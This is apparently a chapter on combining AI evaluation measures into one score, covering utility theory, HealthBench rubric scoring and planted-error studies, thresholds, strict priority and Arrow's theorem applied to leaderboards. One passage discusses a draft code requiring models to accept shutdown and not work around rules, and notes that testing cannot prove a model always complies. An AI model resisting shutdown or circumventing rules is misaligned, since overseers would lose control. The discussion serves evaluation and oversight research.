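These percentages depend on where each scale starts. The Government Analysis Function warns that only differences between total values are meaningful, not ratios. If the scales started at points that made every total 0.2 lower, the current policy would achieve 41% of the best result, even though no patient would be treated differently. A fairer summary is that the new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the ideal one. A much simpler rule, which gives each heart to the patient with the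 most predicted years to gain, closes 77% of the gap, so most of the improvement comes from the objective with the largest weight.

The 26 respondents came from academic communities, and the researchers excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Patients waiting for a heart might answer differently, especially those who are hard to match. For that objective, the spread in weights was larger than the average, so a policy using a weight of 0.10 would suit some of these 26 people much better than others.

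## Combining the attributes into one score

The hospital's totals depend on two assumptions. The first is that a single number can represent how good an assistant is for the people who supplied the weights. The second is that they can find this number by adding up values for separate attributes. Decision theorists have worked out what each assumption requires, and the second requires much more.

### What makes a single number possible

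In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between gambles. Buying an AI system is a gamble in their sense, because nobody knows exactly how it will perform after the trial. The theorem has four conditions. For the hospital's managers, they would be:

- Given any two gambles, the managers prefer one or find them equally good (completeness).
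- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity).
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, there is some chance of getting A, and otherwise C, that they find exactly as good as B (continuity).
- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases (independence).

If the managers' preferences meet these conditions, an evaluator can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the managers always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility. The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the evaluator asks the managers to compare getting it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and to say what chance of the best would make the two equally good. If they say 70%, the outcome's utility is 0.7.

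People often break the fourth condition in experiments, especially when one option has a certain outcome. Defenders of the theorem reply that it describes how a consistent person would choose, which is a reasonable standard for a hospital spending public money. But the theorem does not make the managers' preferences wise or provide a way to compare their utilities with the patients'.

### When the parts add up

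The theorem assigns a number to each complete outcome, such as 90% acceptable replies with 2 serious errors per 1,000 at 6 cents per reply. Four attributes at five levels each produce 625 such outcomes, which is too many to ask anyone about. It is more practical to ask about each attribute separately and combine the answers. Keeney and Raiffa, whose tests for a list of attributes appeared earlier, set out three conditions that make this possible to different degrees.

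Preferential independence concerns choices between known outcomes. Two attributes meet this condition if the way someone trades one for the other does not depend on the levels of the remaining attributes. A hospital that would pay 2 cents more per reply to get 94% acceptable replies instead of 90% would probably do so whether replies take one second or two. The condition can fail when the amount of checking by staff varies. If a nurse reads every draft, managers may prefer 94% acceptable replies with 4 serious errors per 1,000 to 90% with 2, because the nurse will catch most of the errors. If replies go straight to patients, managers may prefer the option with fewer serious errors. When there are at least three attributes and every pair meets the condition, a weighted sum can rank known outcomes correctly, given some technical assumptions.

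Utility independence means that preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. A hospital that prefers a guaranteed price of 6 cents to an even chance of 2 or 12 cents will probably do so however fast the assistant is. But its choice between a guaranteed availability of 94% and an even chance of 90% or 99.9% may depend on what happens to waiting messages when the assistant fails. If the assistant passes them to staff, the hospital might take the gamble, which has the higher average. If it loses them, the hospital might well prefer the guaranteed 94%. The hospital prefers more availability in both cases, but its attitude to risk differs.

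Additive independence is the strictest condition, and it has a simple test. Imagine two gambles on a system with two attributes:

- an even chance of the best on both or the worst on both
- an even chance of the best on the first and worst on the second, or the reverse

Each attribute has a 50% chance of being at its best in either gamble, so someone whose preferences are additive must find the two gambles equally good. A company that uses a model to translate manuals and sort invoices might be indifferent between them, because a failure at one job doesn't affect the value of the other. A software team buying an agent to find and fix bugs would prefer the first gamble, because finding bugs is worth much less if the agent can't fix them. A developer would prefer the second gamble if the attributes were two safeguards, such as a model that refuses dangerous requests and a filter that blocks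 dangerous answers, because either safeguard alone would stop most of the harm.

If the condition holds, utility has the additive form *u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + …, where each *u* on the right is the utility of one attribute from 0 to 1, and the weights *k* add up to 1. If two attributes are only utility independent of each other, the form is

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

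*k*₁ is the utility of a system that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second. To find it, the evaluator compares getting that system for certain with a gamble between a system that is best on both attributes and one that is worst on both. *k*₁ is the probability of getting the best system that would make the two options equally good. The last term is the interaction between the attributes. When both attributes are good, it adds value if the weights sum to less than 1 and subtracts value if they sum to more than 1. It disappears if they sum to exactly 1.

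Suppose the software team gives each attribute a weight of 0.3. An agent at (1, 0), which finds bugs perfectly but fixes none, has a utility of 0.30. An agent at (0.5, 0.5) has a utility of 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. With equal additive weights, the two agents would tie at 0.50. The table also includes the developer with two safeguards, each with a weight of 0.7.

| | Weights of 0.3 | Weights of 0.5 | Weights of 0.7 |
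|---|---|---|---|
| System at (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| System at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Swing weighting cannot detect any of this, because dividing the ratings by their total forces the weights to add up to 1.

For more attributes, we can use the multiplicative form 1 + *Ku* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂)…, with *K* chosen so that a system that is best on every attribute scores 1. Because *K* alone controls every interaction, this form suits attributes that all reinforce each other or all substitute for each other, but not a set where some pairs reinforce and others substitute.

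Failing the lottery test doesn't always mean that the attributes interact. A cautious buyer may dislike the first gamble because it has a 50% chance of giving the worst level of every attribute. That buyer can still rank known results with a weighted sum, provided the attributes are preferentially independent. A weighted sum is therefore easier to justify when the systems' performance is known than when it is uncertain.

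### HealthBench as a sum

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent example of an additive score. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create it. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that the UK's AI Security Institute uses, explains the scoring. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and another language model judges whether the reply meets each one separately. The reply gains points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for meeting undesirable ones. The evaluator divides the result by the total positive points available, so a reply that does everything right scores 1. A reply with enough faults can score below 0, but the final average across conversations has a minimum of 0.

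In the documentation's example, a woman with diabetes is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. A reply gets 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for telling her how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

Suppose one reply meets all four desirable criteria but invents a fact. It gets 14 of 22 points, or 0.64. A plainer reply only explains the need for insulin and how to monitor her safety, and invents nothing. It gets 12 points, or 0.55. The first reply scores higher because the points for reassurance and the standard reminder to ask a doctor more than make up for the points lost to the invented fact.

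A penalty of more than 10 points for inventing information would solve this particular problem, because the plainer reply would then score higher. Physicians can set the points for an error to reflect how serious it is, so the objection here is to the weights, not to adding points together.

Other cases are harder to fix. A clear, confident explanation helps a patient when the advice is right, but makes her more likely to follow it when it is dangerously wrong. Because clarity is better in the first case and worse in the second, even preferential independence fails, and no fixed number of points for clarity can be correct in both.

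Adding also hides whether a model's successes occur together. We can show this by applying the lottery test to conversations instead of chances. Imagine 1,000 conversations, each scored on two equally weighted criteria: recommending the right drug and giving the right dose. One model meets both criteria in 500 conversations and neither in the rest. Another meets exactly one in every conversation. Both score 50%, although the second model never gives a patient a correct prescription.

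The offsetting matters only if the error lowers the score in the first place. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert a single medical error wherever one would fit, and scored the original and altered versions by the same criteria. In 57.7% of the 1,921 pairs the score did not change, and in 11.2% the altered answer scored higher. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample of 117 altered answers from the wider experiment. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

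Wrong doses were among the errors that HealthBench was worst at detecting. The reviewers agreed that every wrong dose in their sample could change a patient's care, but the original answer scored higher than the altered one in only about 20% of the dosage pairs. The physicians who wrote the criteria could not anticipate every number that a model might get wrong. The errors were planted, so the figures do not show how often models make such mistakes, and the original answers may also have contained errors. But the figures still show that many dangerous errors have, in effect, a weight of zero, which a different formula would not change.

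OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks for clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the new benchmark's score as adjusted for length, which makes it harder to gain points by writing more. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), criteria are still worth between −10 and +10 points. The benchmark has about 2 criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in the sample from the original HealthBench. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers to the new benchmark, the score stayed the same 89.2% of the time.

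The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports launch scores of 59.0 for the product and 43.7 for physicians. This is evidence that the product's answers contained more of what physicians wanted, but weak evidence about which made more dangerous errors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) goes further by combining several health evaluations, including HealthBench Professional, into one aggregate. It also reports errors separately, finding that the proportion of ChatGPT's health answers to real users with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That figure is more useful to someone worried about mistakes, although it also depends on what the monitors can detect.

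### The price of a year of life

A formula that rewards balance also sets trade-offs, and they can be harder to see than in a sum. A well-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines a country's scores for life expectancy, education and income, each from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of the three, so a high income score could make up for a very low health score at a constant rate. To prevent this, the UN switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62, while a country with 0.7 on all three gets 0.70 either way.

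Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much annual income per person would have to rise to keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was about $9,000 in the richest countries but only $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have increased the country's score.

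The figure is so low because Zimbabwe's income was about $176 and the income scale started at $163, so its income score was barely above 0. One more dollar would have raised that score by about 7%. One more year of life, from 47 to 48 on a scale that started at 20, would have raised the life score by about 4%. When scores are multiplied, equal percentage changes have equal effects, so a year of life was worth about half a dollar of income.

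The formula and the starting point of the scale together implied that a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth 51 cents, though nobody at the UN had decided this. The UN's defender in the debate thought it was a mistake to calculate such figures at all. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that every composite index contains trade-offs and that people need to know them to judge the index. This seems clearly right, and the same calculation is possible for any AI score that combines cost with errors.

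The new formula has a better defence. Sudhir Anand criticised it for making an extra year of life add more to the index in a rich country than in a poor one. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, answers that a year lived in good conditions is better for the person who lives it. Saving lives in poor countries can still have priority, because improvements for people who are worse off may count for more. On this view, the index measures how well a country is doing, and whom to help first is a separate judgement.

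This justifies a difference between rich and poor countries, but not a factor of more than 17,000 when the richest country's income was 460 times the poorest's. Fleurbaey accepts that an index that multiplies its components is very sensitive near their zero points. He recommends setting zero at a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters, or at least checking whether other choices of zero would change the conclusions.

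The hospital would face the same problem if it multiplied. With the managers' weights as powers, assistant C gets 0.58, almost the same as B, whereas with the weighted sum C won by 0.70 to 0.58. C loses its lead because it scores near the bottom of the range for acceptable replies. Assistant A gets 0 because its price of 12 cents is the worst in the hospital's range, so it scores 0 on price and the whole product is 0. If the range ended at 13 cents, A would get 0.21 with the same weights. A hospital that multiplies therefore has to choose the worst end of each range as carefully as the weights.

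### Rules that forbid offsetting

Some evaluators would rather rule out certain trade-offs. The simplest way is to set a threshold that a system must meet before its other qualities count. If the hospital allows at most 3 serious errors per 1,000 replies, it rejects A and compares B and C as before.

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a lung cancer benchmark, uses such a rule. An answer earns points for completeness, but any critical safety error makes the whole answer a failure. Two later proposals keep the total and report dangerous errors next to it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has doctors list the dangerous errors for each case in advance, so that "a high composite cannot erase a flagged error". *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) also records critical failures separately, so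 that an average does not hide them. All of these rules depend on someone noticing the error, so they can miss a wrong dose if no criterion covers it.

A threshold does not always prevent unsafe answers from scoring well. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. To stop models from earning credit for scattered correct points, it gives a reply no credit until it meets 10 criteria, about the average for answers written by physicians, and then more credit for each further criterion. But a reply that meets 25 criteria and recommends a lethal dose still scores very well. Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet added penalties for unsafe advice.

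Under this rule, GPT-5.2's score falls from 52.1% to 32.9%. Most of the drop occurs because the first nine criteria no longer earn anything, so it is not good evidence that many of the model's replies missed the threshold. A model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case would be well above the threshold each time and would still score only 31.6%.

The rule also favours uneven performance. A model that meets 20 criteria in half the cases and none in the other half gets 26%, while one that meets 10 in every case gets 5%. An ordinary average would give both 33%. The uneven model may be better if 10 criteria are too few for a useful reply, but a patient who does not know which half her case will fall in might reasonably prefer the consistent one.

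Thresholds also turn small measurement errors into large differences in the result. Suppose the hospital tests each assistant on 1,000 replies and rejects any that makes more than 3 serious errors. If B's true rate is 2 per 1,000, it will fail about 14% of the time, and if A's true rate is 4 per 1,000, it will pass about 43% of the time. To reduce this problem, the hospital can test more replies or replace the cut-off with a value function that falls steeply near the limit.

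Strict priority goes further than a threshold. The evaluator ranks the attributes and compares systems on the first one, using the second only to break ties, then the third, and so on. Theorists call this method lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

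Strict priority conflicts with the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Consider three outcomes: a clear reply without a serious error, an unclear reply without one, and a reply with a serious error. Someone who gives safety strict priority prefers them in that order, but would not accept even a tiny chance of the third to get the first instead of the second. No probability makes a gamble between the first and third exactly as good as the second, so no utility function can represent this person's preferences.

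The main objection is that a tiny gain on the first attribute outweighs any loss on the others. Suppose the hospital sends 100,000 replies a year and gives serious errors strict priority. One assistant makes 1.000 serious errors per 1,000 replies, and 60% of its replies are acceptable. Another makes 1.001, and 90% of its replies are acceptable. The hospital must choose the first, which makes one fewer serious error every ten years but writes 30,000 more unacceptable replies each year. Two measured rates are almost never exactly equal, so the lower attributes would hardly ever affect the choice.

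The same rule, applied literally to human control, would favour an assistant that asks permission before every step over one that asks only before deleting files or sending messages. The first assistant gives people slightly more control, and under strict priority no amount of unfinished work could outweigh that.

A threshold weakens the objection. The hospital could treat any assistant with at most 1.5 serious errors per 1,000 as safe enough and choose among those by weighing their other merits against each other. Microsoft's requirements make most sense as thresholds. Whether a model accepts shutdown and whether it refuses to work around the rules are yes-or-no matters on a given occasion. Once it does both, there is no obvious reason to prefer a model that also interrupts people constantly.

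Someone still has to decide how reliable the model must be. No test can show that a model will accept shutdown every time. If it does so in all of 10,000 trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that drafts letters for a nurse to check, but much too high for one that can change patients' prescriptions by itself.

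## Ranking systems when the measures share no common scale

The formulas so far all require putting accuracy, errors and cents on a common scale. An evaluator who doesn't trust any such scale can instead rank the systems on each measure, such as accuracy or speed, and combine the rankings without considering how big the differences are. The evaluation then resembles an election in which the measures are voters and the systems are candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call benchmarks that combine rankings "ordinal" and benchmarks that average scores "cardinal".

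Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, therefore also applies to benchmarks, and so does its best-known negative result.

### A cycle among three models

The simplest rule is majority voting: one system ranks above another if it is better on more of the measures. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, two OpenAI models and one from Alibaba (Qwen1.5) had these results:

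| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

One model beats another if it does better on at least two of the three measures, accuracy, time and length. Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Every model loses to one of the others, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority voting in 1785.

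The cycle arises because a majority vote counts every win equally, regardless of its margin. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes but loses by 25 percentage points of accuracy. Deciding that 25 points matter more than a fraction of a byte would break the cycle, but the evaluator chose voting to avoid such judgements.

### Mean win rate

Ordinal leaderboards usually rank systems by mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a system wins, averaged over all opponents and measures. This rule cannot produce a cycle because it gives each system a number, and numbers can always be put in order. The resulting ranking is the same as under the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. In the formal logic example, each model gets three points, so all three tie.

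The rule's weakness appears when someone adds another system. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, which rank three models and then four:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

When models are ranked by their total pairwise wins across tasks, adding a model can change the relative ranking of two others. In an example with three models and nine tasks, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for ten wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, also for ten wins, so they tie for first place. A fourth model is then added that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although every task still ranks the two as it did before.

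Zhang and Hardt report a win rate of 17/36 for model 1, but their rankings give 16/36, and model 2 has the highest win rate with either figure. Four models form six pairs, so nine tasks produce 54 wins, and the four models' wins add up to 54 only if model 1 has 16.

Nobody would choose model 4, since model 2 dominates it, but its presence still decides which model ranks first. The same thing happens on real leaderboards. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two models in HELM, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether a weaker Cohere model was in the comparison. Companies often release a model in several sizes, and the largest usually beats the smaller versions at nearly everything, so including them gives it extra wins. A developer could do this deliberately by submitting many slightly worse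 copies of its model.

Gordienko and colleagues tested whether adding a model could change the order of the others in the 57 MMLU subjects. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average position on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two of the original 15. On world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth when Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, which moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

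### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to look for a better voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that none can avoid all these problems. If there are at least three systems and at least two measures, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- **Consistent ranking:** the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result however the measures rank the systems.
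- **Weak Pareto:** a system that is better than another on every measure ranks above it overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single measure such that whichever system is better on it always ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two systems depends only on how each measure orders those two.

Each condition is easy to meet if the evaluator gives up another:

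| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Consistent ranking |
| Mean win rate | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Strict priority for one measure | Non-dictatorship |
| Alphabetical order | Weak Pareto |

The proof shows that any rule meeting the other conditions must have a dictator. It is easiest to follow with three measures (accuracy, time and length) and the assumption that the same pattern of wins always gives the same result, whichever two systems are compared. The full proof does not need this assumption. The version below adapts a short proof by Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*.

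1. Suppose system X is worse than system Y on all three measures. By weak Pareto, Y ranks higher.
2. Now let X overtake Y on accuracy, then on time, then on length. At the end X must rank higher, so at one of these steps Y loses its lead. Suppose that this happens at time, as it would under majority voting.
3. We now know two things about the rule. A system that is better only on accuracy ranks lower, and a system that is better on both accuracy and time ranks at least equal.
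4. Take any fast system F and any slower system S, whatever their accuracy and length. Add a system M that is the most accurate of the three, gives the longest answers, and is slower than F but faster than S.
5. M beats S on accuracy and time, so M ranks at least equal to S. M beats F only on accuracy, so F ranks above M. In a consistent ranking, F must then rank above S.
6. By independence, adding M made no difference to the order of F and S. The faster system therefore always ranks higher, which makes time a dictator.

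If Y had lost its lead at accuracy or at length, the same argument would have made that measure the dictator.

Independence is the condition people most often want to drop, and there is some case for dropping it, because the other systems in a ranking can provide evidence about the size of a difference. If ten models fall between X and Y on accuracy and none falls between them on speed, the gap in accuracy is probably more significant, and the Borda count gives it more weight. But this evidence is only as good as the set of models, since ten near-copies from one developer would widen the gap in ranks as much as ten independently developed ones.

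### How far real rankings move

Arrow proved that every rule can go wrong, but not how often. To find out, Zhang and Hardt studied seven cardinal benchmarks and eleven ordinal ones. The cardinal ones included MMLU and two older collections of language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The ordinal ones included three parts of HELM and seven parts of its counterpart for image generators.

They first measured each benchmark's *diversity*, meaning how much its tasks disagree about the ranking of models. With *n* tasks and *m* models, they add up each model's ranks over all the tasks and calculate

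diversity = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. If every task gives the same ranking, the totals are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are nearly equal and diversity is close to 1.

They also measured *sensitivity*, which is how much an irrelevant change could alter the final ranking. For ordinal benchmarks, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would reorder them most. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which brings the models' scores on a task closer together without changing their expected order. They then searched for the combination of replacements that changed the ranking most.

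More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 among the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 among the ordinal ones. The Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst changes reversed 54% of its pairs. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12% of its pairs changed. On more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models at least half the length of the list.

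This is a serious difficulty for holistic evaluation. If every task ranks the systems in the same order, reweighting the tasks can't change the overall ranking, but then one task would have been enough. An evaluation that covers many different things will produce more conflicting rankings, so its overall ranking will depend more on how the evaluator combines them.

The problem is probably smaller in everyday use than these figures suggest, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the worst case. Their test for cardinal benchmarks is also open to question. Replacing half of a task's answers with random ones halves the differences between models on that task, which affects the average in the same way as halving the task's weight. The search could replace 99% of a task's answers or more, so it could make one task count a hundred times as much as another. Someone who thinks the sizes of differences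 matter would not call that change irrelevant. The benchmarks all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not describe current leaderboards.

Some voting rules give more stable rankings than others when new systems are added. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) offer eight rules for ranking AI systems in *Vote'n'Rank*. They started with two random systems from GLUE, added the other 28 one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed 8.0 times on average with the Borda count, and 2.8 times with Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a system beats by majority and subtracts how many beat it. With a plain average of scores, the order never changed, because no system's average depends on the others.

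The choice of rule can also change which entries rank highly. When Rofin and colleagues ranked entries on GLUE only by the number of tasks on which they came first, the human baseline rose 13 places to second, because people were the best at a few tasks and mediocre at others.

Voting also needs weights, because if each measure has one vote, an attribute with many measures gets many votes. Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on performance, resource use (energy and time), and social bias. Each task had four measures of resource use, so the Borda count favoured small, efficient models when every measure had one vote. DistilBERT, a compressed model, came first when performance had a weight of 0.4 and the other two groups had 0.3 each. When the researchers ranked the models within each group before combining the groups with the same weights, ALBERT came first. DeBERTa, which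 had the best average performance, did not come first under any of these methods.

Splitting the hospital's "acceptable replies" into three measures changed the winner under equal weights, and it would matter here too. Assistant C beats assistant A by three votes to one, but if A led on all three new measures, they would tie with three votes each.

### When measures cannot disagree in every way

Arrow's proof assumes an unrestricted domain, which means a ranking rule has to handle every combination of rankings, including that of system M, which has the best accuracy, the longest answers and a middling speed. Gordienko and colleagues reply that metrics don't produce every possible ranking, and that majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions if the rankings have enough structure. They describe three kinds of structure that suffice.

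Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can arrange the models along a line so that each metric has one best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed best at the small end and accuracy best somewhere near the large end. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 was also second on accuracy and speed, so it beat each of the others by two metrics to one. With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last, as is true of the older GPT-4 here. On MMLU's formal logic questions, every model comes last on some metric, and the pairwise comparisons form a cycle.

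Rankings are *group-separable* if any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. For example, two large models might both be more accurate than two small ones, while both small ones are faster than both large ones. Majority voting can then settle the order of the groups and the order within each group separately. For both single-peaked and group-separable rankings, the guarantee requires an odd number of metrics, so that votes cannot tie.

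The third kind is *near-consensus*, in which any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. All the differences must then involve the same pair. A cycle needs three models that beat each other in turn, and differences over a single pair cannot create one.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how common such structure is by combining 83 groups of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, and checking each combination on all 57 MMLU subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

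They also found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is consistent with the 93.65%, because they counted a subject if it had even one cycle. They searched many combinations of models and metrics in each subject, so even rare cycles would appear in almost all of them.

The headline figure is less reassuring than it looks, however, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy. They differ only in how strictly they treat extra text and formatting. The results for sets of three metrics show how much this matters:

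| Metrics | Consistent majority ranking | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% | 82.39% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% | 39.79% |

If two accuracy metrics nearly always agree, a majority vote among three metrics will nearly always match their ranking, whatever the third metric is. The result is consistent because it is more or less the accuracy ranking, which makes accuracy close to a dictator, a single criterion that decides the outcome. Only the last row involves a real trade-off between accuracy, speed and length.

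In that row, the real rankings seem no more structured than random ones. Random rankings of the same groups of models by three metrics would be single-peaked 46.13% of the time, more often than the real ones. They would also give a consistent majority about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the real rankings in the last row did. The 66.64% is the wrong comparison for those majorities because it includes sets with an even number of metrics, where tied votes make consistent rankings rarer. The structure that avoids Arrow's problem is therefore common when the metrics measure much the same thing, but evaluators need it most when the metrics measure different things.

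Results are weaker still on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, where Gordienko and colleagues compared seven standard methods on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. No dataset gave single-peaked rankings, and only four gave group-separable ones. Majority voting still produced a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, which is possible because any of the three kinds of structure guarantees such a ranking but isn't required for one.

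When none of the conditions holds, they recommend the following procedure:

1. Check whether majority voting happens to give a consistent ranking anyway, and if so, report it.
2. If it does not, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If none does, report the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. Then choose from this shortlist by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy.

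On OpenML, 40 datasets had no consistent ranking of the models. One model still beat all the others on 21 of them, and on 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist left out at least one model.

This advice is sensible for someone who has to pick a model, and it shows where the measures conflict, but it does not escape Arrow's problem. Suppose a buyer applies it to the formal logic results. If the only options are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the buyer will choose GPT-3.5, which wins on time and length. Adding Qwen1.5 creates a cycle, so the shortlist contains all three models, and choosing by accuracy selects GPT-4. A model the buyer does not choose has changed the choice between the other two. Okasha (2011) explains in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that rules that pick only the best option, without ranking the rest, face similar impossibility results if they must meet some quite reasonable conditions.

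### A parallel argument about scientific theories

Okasha studied how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn had argued that they judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single formula for combining these criteria is correct. In his view, many formulas are acceptable, because two scientists can weigh simplicity against accuracy differently without either being irrational. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter and concluded that if the criteria only rank the theories, Arrow's theorem leaves no acceptable formula at all.

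Morreau's reply resembles that of Gordienko and colleagues. Some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. New data may change which theory fits best, but not which is simplest. In a small model with seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain would contain more than two billion combinations of rankings, while the possible bodies of data could produce at most 511. Similarly, if three AI models have fixed prices, their order by price is the same whatever subject an evaluator tests them on.

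Okasha had considered this solution and thought it unpromising. The rankings might be restricted if, say, greater simplicity always reduced accuracy, but he saw no guarantee that such restrictions would be of the right kind to help. The MMLU results partly support him. Accurate models are often slower, which restricts the rankings, but adding length as a third metric is enough to produce cycles.

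Morreau also found that his reply has a limit, because the variety that Arrow's theorem needs can come from many different theories instead of many possible rankings of the same ones. Suppose that for every way the criteria could rank three items, they rank some three theories that way. Then no rule can produce consistent rankings, respect weak Pareto, avoid a dictator and treat all pairs of theories alike.

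This is a bigger problem for a leaderboard than for a hospital. The hospital has only three assistants to compare and can check whether their rankings contain a cycle. The people who run a leaderboard have to announce a rule before they know which models will be submitted, and they can hardly use different rules for different developers' models. The more varied the models they accept, the more likely three of them are to form a cycle.

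### Using the sizes of the differences

The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings. Okasha takes this idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Arrow's framework leaves out how much better one option is than another for the same voter and does not allow comparisons between voters. Sen had in mind comparing benefits between people, but the same information is missing when AI systems are only ranked on accuracy and on speed.

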